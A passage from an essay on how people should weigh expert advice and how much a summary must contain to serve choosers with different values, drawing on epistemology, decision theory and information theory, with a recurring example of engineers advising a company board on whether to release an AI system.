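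Relying on cues generally made politically sophisticated participants more likely to vote correctly and novices less likely to do so. This is a problem for the view, because cues are supposed to help novices. One likely reason is that using a cue takes some knowledge. A voter who hears that the National Organization for Women has endorsed a candidate still has to know what the group wants and whether she agrees with it. Some cues can mislead experts too. Anyone who relied on party to predict a candidate's position on abortion would have been wrong about Christine Todd Whitman, a Republican governor of New Jersey who supported abortion rights.

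These results conflict less than they seem to. Lupia sorted voters by whether they knew one particular cue, while Bartels studied voters with whatever cues they had. The insurers' position could be an excellent guide for people who knew it even if most uninformed voters in a presidential election have nothing as good. Car insurance is also a single subject on which an insurer's motives are easy to guess, whereas a president decides on hundreds of subjects. Lupia's doctoral thesis, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (1991), had shown that voters can choose as they would with full information if they can take cues from enough credible people, and that without such cues even rational voters can bring about the outcome they like least.

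The studies also define a good vote in different ways. Lupia compared voters' choices with those of better-informed people, Bartels with an estimate of how the same voters would have chosen if informed, and Lau and Redlawsk with the views the voters already held. Using this last standard, Lau and Redlawsk later found that about 70 per cent of voters chose correctly in the same elections that Bartels had studied. That is less impressive than it sounds, because random choice would be correct 50 per cent of the time in a two-candidate race. Bartels also points out that Lau and Redlawsk's method accepts people's opinions of the candidates' performance even if those opinions are wrong.

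None of these studies randomly assigned who received a cue. The voters who knew the insurers' position may have differed from other voters in other ways, such as how much they disliked insurers, and the novices who relied on cues may have been the ones who would have struggled anyway. The evidence for endorsements is strongest where the endorser's interest is clear and bears directly on the choice, but even there it does not prove that the endorsement caused the better votes.

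### Letting an authority's view replace one's own

Suppose the patient has found a doctor he has good reason to trust. He could treat her opinion as a reason to weigh with his own, or he could let it replace them. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues for the second in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She adapts Joseph Raz's idea that the directives of a legitimate political authority replace the reasons people would otherwise act on. In her version, a person should let an authority's belief replace his own reasons if he is more likely to reach the truth by adopting that belief than by working it out himself.

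A calculation shows the appeal of this view. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the doctor is right 90 per cent of the time and the patient 60 per cent, and that their errors are independent. In 100 cases, they will disagree in 42, and the doctor will be right in 36 of those. If the patient follows his own judgment in a third of the disagreements, chosen at random, he avoids 2 of her errors and makes 12 new ones. He is then right in 80 cases, compared with 90 if he had always followed her advice.

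However, a patient who weighed the two opinions correctly would also side with the doctor in all 42 cases, so the calculation supports following her but doesn't show that he must discard his own reasons. Those reasons still matter if they help him identify any of the 6 cases in which she is wrong. If he knows about a drug allergy that she is unaware of, he should use that knowledge. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey raises a related objection, that someone who sets aside all his own reasons has no way to notice when an authority has said something outrageous.

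Arnon Keren, another philosopher, agrees with Zagzebski that an authority's view should replace other reasons, but rejects her attempt to explain this on the model of political authority. He starts instead from trust, arguing in *Trust and Belief* (2014) that a reason to trust someone is partly a reason not to take precautions against her failing. A client who hires an accountant and then redoes every sum is relying on his own arithmetic, and has saved himself no work. Much of what people want from a recommendation is to be spared this kind of checking. But a chooser who trusts the wrong person has then given up the checks that might have revealed the mistake.

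### Choosing between two experts

Deference is harder when experts disagree. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice who cannot judge the subject can choose between two rival experts. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and reputation among other specialists, their interests and biases, and their track records.

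The experts' arguments are the hardest for a novice to use, because they rest on claims he cannot check. Goldman allows that the novice may learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves serious ones unanswered, the first may well know more. But a novice can mistake practice at debating for knowledge of the subject, and often cannot tell whether an answer was good.

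Counting how many experts agree helps a novice only to the extent that the experts reached their views independently. Suppose a novice has no initial opinion on whether surgery is best, and an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time recommends it. The odds that surgery is best are then 4 to 1. If a second, equally reliable expert examines the patient separately and agrees, the odds rise to 16 to 1. If the second expert simply repeats whatever the first says, the odds stay at 4 to 1, and a hundred more who did the same would make no difference. Goldman's example is a guru with devoted disciples. The board had the same problem with the auditor who had read only the engineers' conclusions.

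Credentials can rule out impostors, and most people can find out whether a surgeon has a licence. They are less useful for deciding between two licensed surgeons, and they require the novice to trust whoever awarded them. An expert's interests are often easier to judge. A novice can understand that one of the surgeons owns a share of the clinic where the operation would be done. But an expert with nothing to gain can still be incompetent, and everyone in a field may share the same bias.

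Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's past technical claims, even if they could not have judged them when they were made. Few people can calculate when an eclipse will occur, but anyone in the right place can see whether it occurs on the predicted day. A driver can likewise tell whether his car starts after a repair.

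So the non-expert can make good use of experts' track records when results soon become clear, and of their interests when somebody discloses them. Credentials help him exclude the unqualified. He can use the number of experts who hold each view if he knows something about how they formed it, but he should put little weight on his own impression of their arguments. He has least to go on with one-off decisions and new technologies, where no expert has yet had many predictions tested.

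Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic, at least about public controversies. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that someone with an ordinary education and access to the web can judge whom to believe about climate change. He can rank people by expertise, from those with no scientific training up to leading researchers in the relevant field. He can check their honesty by looking for conflicts of interest and past deception. He can also check whether they avoid peer review or keep repeating claims that others have refuted. Then he can look up whether the researchers who pass these tests agree.

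Climate change is a favourable case for Anderson's tests because the field is large and well established, and other people have already surveyed its researchers. The tests help less when two honest and well-qualified doctors disagree about one patient, or when a field is too new to have a consensus. They also take time and some skill. An ordinary person could carry them out, but most people may not, and Lau and Redlawsk's novices did badly with much simpler cues.

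### What a recommendation leaves out

Even good advice can leave a chooser worse informed if it stops her from investigating for herself. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model this for people who receive advice from an AI system and then decide how much more to investigate before acting. They assume a chooser who reasons perfectly with probabilities and knows exactly how reliable the advice is. The effort of investigating further depends on how much it reduces her uncertainty on average, and she maximizes the utility of her act minus that effort. The researchers, however, judge the advice only by the utility of the act, because a patient experiences the treatment and not the hours his doctor spent reading records.

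In their example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who has one of three conditions. Treatment is worth 1 if he has the low-risk condition (probability 0.3), −3 if he has a condition that makes treatment harmful (probability 0.6), and 3 if he has the severe condition (probability 0.1). Giving no treatment is always worth 0. A doctor who always knew the condition would average 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. Without AI advice, the doctor in the model orders tests that cost her 0.244 and raise the average value of her decisions to 0.364.

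Now suppose an AI system tells her, always correctly, whether the condition is severe. She treats the one patient in ten who has the severe condition, which gives an average value of 0.3 across all patients. Each of the others has a one-in-three chance of the low-risk condition. Treating them all would do more harm than good, and tests to find those who would benefit are no longer worth their cost to her, so she stops testing and treats none of them. The average value of her decisions falls from 0.364 to 0.300, about 17.6 per cent. Her own net utility rises from 0.120 to 0.300 because she no longer pays for tests, but patients with the low-risk condition are worse off because they go untreated.

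Chen and colleagues prove that when there are only two states, advice never lowers the average quality of decisions, whatever the acts and utilities, for any search cost of the kind they assume. This result would cover the board's problem with one safe and one harmful state. But it would no longer apply if the system could be harmful in two ways, one that the engineers had tested for and one that they had not.

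More informative advice does not always help either. Whenever some advice is harmful, the researchers can construct a series of increasingly informative signals that make decisions first worse and then better. An adviser who revealed the true state of affairs would leave nothing worth searching for. Advice can do harm when it is good enough to end the search but misses something the search would have found. The model shows that this can happen to a perfectly rational person, but its numbers are invented, so it cannot show how often it happens to real people. Chen and colleagues suggest that organizations using AI advice should track whether their staff still order tests and check records.

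Further searching may turn up a fact that the adviser missed, but it is less likely to reveal that the adviser misread the chooser's values. Voters can partly protect themselves by choosing whose endorsement to follow, but a board usually has only one set of engineers. If those engineers recommend a release because they underestimate how much the directors want to avoid a harmful one, the directors could notice the mistake only if the engineers also stated the risk.

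## The view that a summary must fit the chooser's values

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether an expert can state a risk and leave the value judgments to someone else. If experts can do this, one report could serve choosers who want different things. Otherwise, every summary suits some choosers better than others, and a chooser needs one that fits her own values.

### Accepting a claim or reporting its probability

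Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements, because part of their job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

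Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses. He imagined testing a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finding no live virus. The result gives some probability that the whole batch is safe. That probability might be high enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for a physician who wants to inoculate children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the claim "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" once and for all cannot serve both of them. Applying the physician's stricter standard to everyone doesn't help, because the vet then has to throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys.

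Jeffrey saw two solutions. The scientist could decide separately for each user, as a doctor does when a patient asks what she would choose in his place. Or the scientist could give both users the same probability and let each apply his own values to it.

Rudner had already answered the second suggestion. He thought that anyone who settles on a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value, and so still has to make a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. His reply works for a simple choice. Suppose the safety engineers have two equally credible analyses of their tests, one of which puts the risk of harm at 0.2 and the other at 0.3. They need not accept either, because the expected utility of releasing the system depends only on the average, 0.25. But a weaker form of Rudner's answer still holds,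 because the engineers have to decide when their analysis is good enough to report, and how long they should keep working depends on how much harm an error would do.

Jeffrey admitted that his own position had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes probabilities, which he did not think anyone had, and even with one, scientists would find the work hard in practice. It also looks nothing like ordinary science, where books on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities.

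### Two boards with different stakes

The board in the opening example gains 10 from a safe release and loses 50 from a harmful one, so it should release only if the risk is below 1/6. Suppose a second company might release the same system and would also gain 10 if it were safe, but would lose only 20 if it were harmful. Releasing is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 10 − 30*p*, to the second board, so it should release if the risk *p* is below 1/3.

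At a risk of 0.25, releasing is worth −5 to the first board and 2.5 to the second. If the engineers tell both boards to hold, the advice is good for the first board, but the second gives up a gain of 2.5. The same advice would mislead the second board at any risk between 1/6 and 1/3. If the engineers tell both to release, the first board loses 5. If they report that the risk is 25 per cent, each board can choose correctly by its own values.

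The engineers could try to rescue the recommendation by adding a condition. They could tell both boards to release the system if they would lose less than three times as much from a harmful release as they would gain from a safe one. This is good advice for both boards and any other with the same two options. But the "three" is the odds that the system is safe, 0.75 to 0.25, so the engineers have stated the probability in different words.

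If these two boards are the only readers, the engineers only need to say whether the risk is below 1/6, between 1/6 and 1/3, or above 1/3. Each additional board with a different threshold adds one band. A report meant to serve every possible board has to give the exact risk, because a board's threshold could fall between any two figures. For example, a board that would lose 39 from a harmful release has a threshold of 10/49, or about 0.204, so it should release at a risk of 0.20 and hold at 0.21.

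The same reasoning applies to choices with more acts and more states. Let *q* and *r* be two posteriors that the expert might reach, and let *A<sub>u</sub>*(*q*) be the set of acts that are best for a chooser with utilities *u* if *q* is right. The expert must send different messages for *q* and *r* whenever

$$A_u(q)\cap A_u(r)=\varnothing \quad\text{for some chooser } u \text{ in the audience.}$$

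A message for many choosers must distinguish between any two states of knowledge that would lead at least one of them to act differently. This extends Walsh's rule from a single chooser to a whole audience. Adding choosers can only add distinctions the message must keep.

Jeffrey's proposal runs into trouble because real reports do not give probabilities with unlimited precision. Steele revives Rudner's conclusion on this ground in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012). An adviser often has to fit what she believes to a coarse scale that policy-makers can use, and how she does so depends on which errors she thinks are worse. Steele also distinguishes private from public decisions. A scientist may simply find that she believes something to a certain degree, but publishing a figure is an act with consequences, so it is harder to deny that values bear on it.

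The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, has a scale of this kind, on which "unlikely" covers probabilities from 0 to 33 per cent. If the engineers used the word in that sense, the second board would know that it should release, since its threshold is at the top of the band. The first board's threshold is in the middle. If it regards every risk in the band as equally plausible, releasing and holding look equally good to it, and it does 2.5 worse on average than it would with the number. The scale therefore suits the second board's values much better, though nobody designed it to.

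*Varying evidential standards as a matter of justice*, by Elabbar, reports that philosophers now generally agree that justifying a standard of evidence requires values. They still disagree about whether scientific advisers should hold all claims to the same high standard or vary it. With a fixed standard, readers know what a claim had to pass to get into the report. But people with less to lose miss out on findings that were already good enough for them, which is the drawback Jeffrey found in the strict rule for vaccines.

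### Summaries written before the task is known

Someone writing a leaflet can at least guess what decision its readers face. But an expert often has to write a summary before anyone knows what decision it will inform, as when a scientific panel reviews a field or an engineer documents a system for her successors. A theorem from control theory shows how much such a summary must contain.

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper whose title claims that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that acts on a system to control an outcome. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* explains that Conant and Ashby proved something more modest. Their regulator sees the whole state of the system, and it counts as good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible without needless randomness. The theorem says that such a regulator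 always responds to the same state in the same way. A reader commenting on the explanation objected that a predictable result isn't necessarily a good one. By this definition, a heating system that reliably kept a bedroom at −25°C would be a good regulator.

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, repaired the theorem. He first replaced predictability with expected utility and let the regulator see only part of the system. He then showed that the simplest optimal regulator acts differently on two observations only if they lead to different posteriors. The regulator behaves as if it computed the posterior and then discarded the observation, but it need not contain a posterior anywhere.

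In Wentworth's second version, the regulator sees some data and keeps a summary of it before learning which task it faces. It must then choose an act using only the summary and the task. Wentworth concludes that the smallest summary that still allows the best choice in every task corresponds exactly to the posterior, provided that the set of possible tasks is rich enough. The set is rich enough if, for any two different posteriors, at least one task has a different best act under each.

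The proof has two halves. Suppose first that two sets of data lead to the same posterior. Every act then has the same expected utility after either, in every task, so a summary that told them apart would keep information that no task needs. Now suppose that they lead to different posteriors. By the richness condition, some task calls for different acts. If the summary were the same for both, the regulator would act the same way in that task and do worse than it could have. The smallest summary therefore differs exactly when the posteriors do. (Wentworth assumes for simplicity that each task has only one best strategy.)

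The richness condition sounds technical, but it's easy to satisfy if the tasks can include any bet. Take two posteriors *q* and *r*, and offer a bet that pays

$$q(s)-r(s)-\tfrac12\sum_{t}\big(q(t)^2-r(t)^2\big)$$

in state *s*. The chooser can take the bet or refuse it and get nothing. If *q* is right, the bet's expected payoff is half the sum of the squared differences between *q* and *r*, which is positive. If *r* is right, the expected payoff is the same amount below zero. So the chooser should take the bet under *q* and refuse it under *r*, however close the two posteriors are. A summary that must be good enough for every bet anyone could offer has to keep the whole posterior.

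One reader objected to the claim that the summary itself stores the posterior. *Natural Abstraction* develops this objection by pointing out that systems with different posteriors can have the same smallest summary. Suppose that engineers file a system under A if it passes a test and B if it fails. In one field, A might mean a risk of 0.05 and B a risk of 0.30, while in another A means 0.10 and B means 0.50. The summary is a single letter in both fields, and nobody can recover the risk from the letter alone. The posterior is stored in the letter together with the chooser's knowledge of what to do on seeing it.

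This seems right, and it matters for people who lack expertise. A message can be very short if the chooser already knows what each version of it implies, as a pilot knows what a warning light means. A chooser without that knowledge also needs the expert to explain what the message implies. The theorem measures only what the summary has to convey, so a summary can look short when the reader already has much of the expertise.

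The theorem's standard may also be too strict, since it requires a summary that is perfect for every task in a very large set, including bets that nobody will ever offer. Real audiences are less varied. In the simulation of neck-artery surgery, most patients had the same best choice whatever they heard about the risks, even though their values differed. An expert who knows roughly what her readers want and what they must decide can leave out far more than one who must write for anybody.

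### When one source is better for everyone

Choosers with different values may disagree about which of two sources is better. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that one source is at least as good as another for every chooser if and only if someone who had the first could produce the second by adding noise.

A test might give the right answer 90 per cent of the time, whether the system is safe or harmful. If a careless clerk reverses one result in eight, the reports that reach the board will be right 80 per cent of the time. A test that was 80 per cent accurate would give the board equally reliable reports without the clerk's errors. So nobody can have a reason to prefer an 80 per cent test to a 90 per cent one.

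*Natural Abstraction* gives the proof. One direction is easy, because a chooser with the better source can add the noise herself and then act as she would have with the worse source. For the other direction, suppose the second source is not a garbled version of the first. Then it allows some pattern of behaviour, a way of matching acts to states, that the first source does not. The patterns the first source allows form a convex set, because a chooser can always toss a coin to decide between two of them. A plane can therefore separate the new pattern from this set, and the plane's slope gives the utilities of a chooser who would do better with the second source.

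For most pairs of sources, neither is a garbled version of the other. Suppose the two boards can afford only one of two tests, and both put the initial risk at 0.1. The cautious test fails every harmful system but also one safe system in ten. The lenient test passes every safe system but also three harmful systems in ten. Each board should release a system that passes and hold one that fails.

| | Cautious test | Lenient test |
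|---|---|---|
| First board (a harmful release costs 50) | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| Second board (a harmful release costs 20) | 8.1 | 8.4 |

The figures are expected utilities. The first board should buy the cautious test and the second should buy the lenient one, even though they agree on all the facts. An engineer could not say which test was more informative without knowing which board would use it.

*Natural Abstraction* draws a consequence for summaries from Blackwell's theorem. Suppose two experts each sort the possible states into ten groups and report only the group. Unless they sort the states identically, neither report is better than the other for every chooser. So no ten-message summary is best for everyone, and neither is any one-page leaflet. A report that is better for everyone must contain at least as much information in Shannon's sense, but a report that contains more may still be worse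 for some readers because it is about the wrong things.

### A thousand facts and one question

Communication complexity, a branch of computer science, studies how many bits two parties must exchange to solve a problem. One of its standard problems, INDEX, shows how many more bits an expert may have to send when they don't know what the chooser cares about.

Suppose an expert knows the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a chooser needs the answer to only one of them, but the expert doesn't know which. If the expert has to send a message without hearing from the chooser, and the chooser must never be wrong, the message needs 1,000 bits. There are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible sets of answers but only 2<sup>999</sup> messages of 999 bits, so with 999 bits the expert would have to send the same message for two different sets. A chooser who needs the answer to a question on which those sets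 differ will be wrong in one of the two cases.

If the chooser speaks first, she needs 10 bits to pick out one question from 1,000, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. The expert needs one bit to answer it, which brings the total to 11. If she cares about three questions, she needs 28 bits to name them, and the expert needs three to answer. The decision takes no more knowledge than when the expert spoke first, so nearly all of the 1,000 bits were needed only because the expert didn't know what she cared about.

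This is a good argument for conversation over leaflets, and it supports Oregon's rule that doctors ask patients whether they want to hear more. But an expert with many readers may still do better to publish everything. Ninety-one conversations of 11 bits add up to 1,001 bits, which is more than the expert would need to answer all the questions once. If the document has a good index, readers can find the answers they need without reading the rest.

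The 1,000-bit figure also applies only if every combination of answers is equally plausible. If each of the 1,000 facts has a 1 per cent chance of being a problem, the expert can list the few problems and say that everything else is normal. With an efficient code, this message needs about 81 bits on average. Mechanics, accountants and doctors often report this way, but it works only if the customer knows what "normal" includes.

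The exchange requires the chooser to know what to ask, a weakness that the arithmetic leaves out. A patient who plays the violin may not have heard of the nerve that an operation could damage, but she can still ask whether she might lose the use of her fingers, and the surgeon can work out which risk that concerns. Choosers can often describe what they care about and leave the expert to find the relevant facts. They are less likely to mention things they take for granted. A patient who has never thought about losing her sense of taste won't ask about it, however much she would mind. Anyone who sets a goal for an AI system faces the same difficulty.

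### Accepting a small loss

So far the message has had to be perfect. It can be much shorter if the chooser will put up with some regret. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory, which engineers use to work out how far they can compress a recording before it sounds bad, gives the shortest length for any tolerated loss. For decisions, the loss is the regret:

$$R(D)=\min_{p(m\mid s)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(s,m)]\le D} I(S;M),\qquad d(s,m)=\max_a u(a,s)-u(a_m,s)$$

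Here *a<sub>m</sub>* is the act the chooser takes on hearing message *m*, so *d*(*s*, *m*) is the utility she loses in state *s* by having heard only *m*. *I*(*S*; *M*) is the average number of bits the message conveys about the state. The formula gives the smallest value of *I*(*S*; *M*) among all the ways of turning states into messages that keep the average regret at *D* or less. This is a lower limit, which good codes approach when they cover many facts or decisions at once.

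In the INDEX problem, suppose that each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, that the chooser is equally likely to need any of them, and that a wrong answer costs her 1. The average regret is then the chance of a wrong answer. For error rates up to one half, the formula comes to

$$R(D)=1000\,\big[1+D\log_2 D+(1-D)\log_2(1-D)\big]$$

The table compares this limit with a simpler method, in which the expert sends some of the answers and the chooser guesses the rest.

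| Tolerated error | Fewest bits possible | Bits if the expert sends only some answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 per cent | 919 | 980 |
| 10 per cent | 531 | 800 |
| 25 per cent | 189 | 500 |
| 50 per cent | 0 | 0 |

To get close to the limit, the expert and the chooser agree beforehand on a long list of possible answer sheets, and the expert names the sheet nearest to the truth. Every answer is then a little unreliable, whereas the simpler method gets some answers right and leaves others to chance. A tolerance of 10 per cent nearly halves the message, to 531 bits, but the two would need only 11 if the chooser spoke first. An expert who doesn't know what people want to know therefore saves much more by asking them than by approximating.

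Approximation works better for the two boards, because they care about the same event. If the engineers round the risk to the nearest 5 per cent, there are 21 possible figures, which fit into 5 bits. Rounding moves the risk by at most 0.025, so it can lead the first board to the wrong choice only if the true risk is within 0.025 of 1/6. The board then loses at most 60 × 0.025, or 1.5. The second board loses at most 0.75.

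A third board would lose 5,000 from a harmful release and should hold at any risk above about 0.002. If the true risk is just under 0.025, the engineers round it to zero, the board releases, and its expected loss is about 115. The same rounding does no harm to the first two boards. This illustrates Steele's point that nobody can say a scale is fine enough without some idea of how much its readers could lose.

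Shortening a summary can also change what it should be about. *Natural Abstraction* describes a world with two unrelated features, one with four possible values and the other with five. An act succeeds if it matches one of the features, except that acts aimed at the first feature fail 1 per cent of the time even when they match. An expert who can send only four different messages should report the first feature, because the chooser will then succeed 99 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent if the messages are about the second. With five messages, the expert should report the second feature, and the chooser always succeeds. The best four-message summary has nothing in common with the best five-message summary, so in cases like this an editor can't produce a good short summary by cutting down a good long one.

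### One probability for every chooser

Jeffrey's proposal works best when the choice depends on one uncertain event. People with different values, and even different options, can then combine the same probability with their own utilities.

The number also doesn't have to reflect everything anyone could know about the event, as long as it is well calibrated. Suppose a forecaster gives many systems a 20 per cent risk of harm, and one in five of them proves harmful. Across those systems, the average result of each act equals the expected result a chooser would calculate using the 20 per cent figure. So a chooser who sees only the forecasts can't do better than to take them at face value, whatever her utilities.

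Calibrated forecasts can still be useless. If one system in ten is harmful, a forecaster who puts the risk at 10 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated but tells nobody anything new. Computer scientists have therefore looked for a stronger guarantee. An *omnipredictor* makes predictions that choosers with many different utilities can each use to do about as well as they would with the best rule built for them alone. Researchers have shown how to get omnipredictors from data by requiring calibration within many overlapping groups of cases, as well as overall.

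The guarantee has limits. "The best rule" means the best in a collection the researchers fix in advance, so a rule outside it may do better. The predictor also needs plenty of past cases, and the chooser's act must not affect the event. If releasing the system to a few customers makes harm less likely than releasing it to everyone, the expert has to give a separate probability for each act.

Human experts often fail the calibration test. Issues in Science and Technology reports that Philip Tetlock collected probability judgements from foreign policy experts for many years, compared them with what happened, and found the experts generally overconfident. A single forecast cannot reveal this, because any figure other than 0 or 100 per cent is compatible with whatever happens. Miscalibration also hurts some choosers more than others. Suppose that systems the engineers rate at a 10 per cent risk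 prove harmful a quarter of the time. Both boards release on hearing "10 per cent". The second board is still right to release, but the first loses 5 on average each time it does.

So even the question of which expert forecasts best depends partly on who will use the forecasts. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a penalty once the outcome is clear, and a strictly proper rule is one on which she expects the lowest penalty by reporting what she really believes. There are many such rules. Levinstein, in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, uses a theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish to argue that the right one for a person depends on the decisions she expects to face. Schervish's theorem treats a scoring rule as a weighted sum of the losses from many yes-or-no choices with different thresholds. The familiar squared-error rule gives every threshold from 0 to 1 the same weight:

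$$(1-x)^2=\int_x^1 2(1-t)\,dt,\qquad x^2=\int_0^x 2t\,dt$$

Here *x* is the forecast and *t* is the threshold. The first penalty applies if the event happens and the second if it doesn't. Under this rule, a forecaster who says 0 when the true risk is 0.02 adds only 0.0004 to her expected penalty. But a board that stands to lose 5,000 from a harmful release would lose about 90 on average by believing her. A company that picked its forecasters by squared error could therefore pick people whose forecasts were dangerous for that board, even if they were excellent for most choosers.

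One probability is enough only if everyone cares about the same event. Suppose the system could do harm in ten ways and choosers disagree about how bad each one is. If the losses add up, the expert can give every chooser the same ten probabilities, and each can weight them by how bad she thinks each harm is. If some harms are much worse together than apart, a chooser also needs to know how likely they are to occur together. Ten yes-or-no harms can combine in 1,024 ways, so a summary for every possible chooser may need 1,023 probabilities, with the last one following from the rest.

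## The view that some expert knowledge cannot be shortened

A summary may have to be long because its writer doesn't know what readers value. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that certain expertise cannot be shortened even for a single chooser whose wants the expert knows exactly. The facts may matter only in combination, or the reasons may make sense only to people with the right training. The chooser may lack the concepts that describe the result, or the knowledge may be useful only in large amounts. These claims need separate tests, because a one-word recommendation avoids some of these problems but not others.

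### Facts that matter only together

Suppose the company's AI system sends its output in either an old format or a new one, and the filter that blocks dangerous output can read only one of them. If the formats match, the filter works and the risk of harm is 0. If they don't, some dangerous output gets through and the risk is 0.2. The board thinks each part is equally likely to use either format, whatever the other uses, so the chance of a mismatch is one half. The overall risk is therefore 0.1, as before, and releasing is worth 4.

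An engineer now tells the board that the system uses the new format. The filter is still as likely to match as not, so the risk stays at 0.1 and the board releases as before. Learning only the filter's format wouldn't change the decision either. But if the board learns both facts, it can release when the formats match, for a utility of 10, and hold when they differ, because releasing would then be worth 10 − 60 × 0.2 = −2. Its expected utility rises from 4 to 5. An analyst who ranked the facts one by one would discard both, because each is worth nothing alone, even though together they are worth 1.

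The analyst could instead start from the full briefing and ask what the board would lose without each fact. Here it would lose 1 if either were missing, so both stay in. But this test goes wrong with duplicates. If two reports contain the same decisive finding, the board loses nothing when one is missing, so an analyst who drops every such report drops both. A safer method averages what a fact adds over all the orders in which the board could learn the facts, which gives each format a value of 0.5. This requires the analyst to value every group of facts, and ten facts form 1,023 groups, while twenty form more than a million.

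The example extends to any number of parts if the risk is 0.2 when an odd number of them use the new format and 0 otherwise. A board that knows about all the parts but one still puts the risk at 0.1, so what it has learned doesn't help until it learns about the last part. If five facts out of a hundred interact like this and nobody knows which five, an analyst may have to try about 75 million groups to find them. An engineer who understands filters would think to check the formats.

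This interaction is deliberately extreme. More often, harm needs several things to go wrong at once. Suppose there is an even chance that the system can write working malware and an even chance that its safeguards fail, and the risk is 0.4 if both are true and 0 otherwise. The average risk is again 0.1. Learning only whether the system can write malware is now worth 1, because the board will hold if it can (the risk is then 0.2) and release if it can't. Learning both facts is worth 3.5. Ranking the facts one by one therefore undervalues them but still gives them some value.

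Data from some fields suggest that strong interactions are not very common. The simple rules that Jung and colleagues tested, including the one for bail, only add up points, yet they did nearly as well as methods that can detect interactions. Strong interactions may be more common in engineered systems, because their parts are designed to depend on one another.

Even in the extreme case, the engineers can tell the board that the formats don't match, or just say "hold". Interactions make it hard to select facts, but they don't make the verdict any longer. The rule for reaching the verdict, however, may have no short version. A complete rule for ten yes-or-no facts assigns "release" or "hold" to each of 1,024 combinations, which takes 1,024 bits to write out. Some rules have short descriptions ("hold if an odd number of parts use the new format"), but most do not. There are 2<sup>1024</sup>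 possible rules for ten facts and fewer than 2<sup>1014</sup> descriptions shorter than 1,014 bits, so fewer than one rule in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the full list.

A board therefore needs one bit per release if it can call its engineers before each one, but it may need the whole table to learn to decide future cases by itself.

### Reasons that only the trained can follow

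The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that experts often cannot put what they know into writing. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). His example was that people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand without being able to say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he described a medical student taking a course on chest X-rays. The radiologist comments on details in the lungs, but the student sees only ribs, a heart and some blotches. The student begins to see the details only after weeks of looking and listening, which no written summary could replace.

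Polanyi also gave the physical rule that a cyclist follows to stay upright, which relates the sharpness of each turn to the angle of lean and the square of the speed. The rule is short, but nobody can learn to ride from it. A short, correct statement can still be useless to somebody who lacks the skill to apply it.

Elijah Millgram, in *The Great Endarkenment* (2015), traces the difficulty to specialisation. Each field has its own standards for what counts as a good argument, and people need years of training to apply them. Enlightenment thinkers urged people to think for themselves. According to Millgram, people learned so much by doing so that they had to specialise, and now nobody, expert or not, can assess most of the arguments they rely on. The safety engineers may depend on a statistician whose methods they can't judge, and the statistician on software she can't inspect. If a mistake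 occurs when one specialist passes a result to another, there may be nobody who can notice it.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) that making experts explain themselves to outsiders can damage their work. If an expert's real reasons make sense only to other experts, she can either invent reasons that outsiders will accept, a danger the philosopher Onora O'Neill had already pointed out, or do only what she can justify in public terms and stop using part of her expertise. A museum that must prove its worth to a ministry, for example, may choose exhibitions that draw crowds over ones its curators think are better. Nguyen does not want to abolish transparency, because it also exposes corruption and bias. He thinks institutions have to trade one harm off against the other.

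If engineers must defend every "hold" with a score the directors understand, they may stop mentioning impressions from months of testing that they can't express as a score. If those impressions were any good, the requirement will have made the engineers' advice to the board worse.

One reply is that a chooser can do without the expert's reasons if she has the expert's verdict and record. A patient needs to know whether the radiologist thinks he has a tumour and how often she is right, but he doesn't need to see the details in his lungs himself. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) shows a chess position in which most players would capture with a rook on one side of the board. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays far better than any human, instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side. An amateur who trusts AlphaZero's results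 can play that move without understanding the plan behind it, though he will need another recommendation for the next move.

This answers Polanyi and Millgram well when results come quickly and there have been many similar cases. It answers Nguyen only in part, because a record is also a justification in public terms and people can work to improve it. A surgeon judged by the share of her patients who die can improve her record by turning away the sickest. A chooser who has only a verdict also can't tell whether it already accounts for what she knows. If the engineers say "hold" because of an impression they can't describe, the director with the customer's complaint can't find out whether the impression and the complaint reflect the same fault.

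### Results the chooser has no words for

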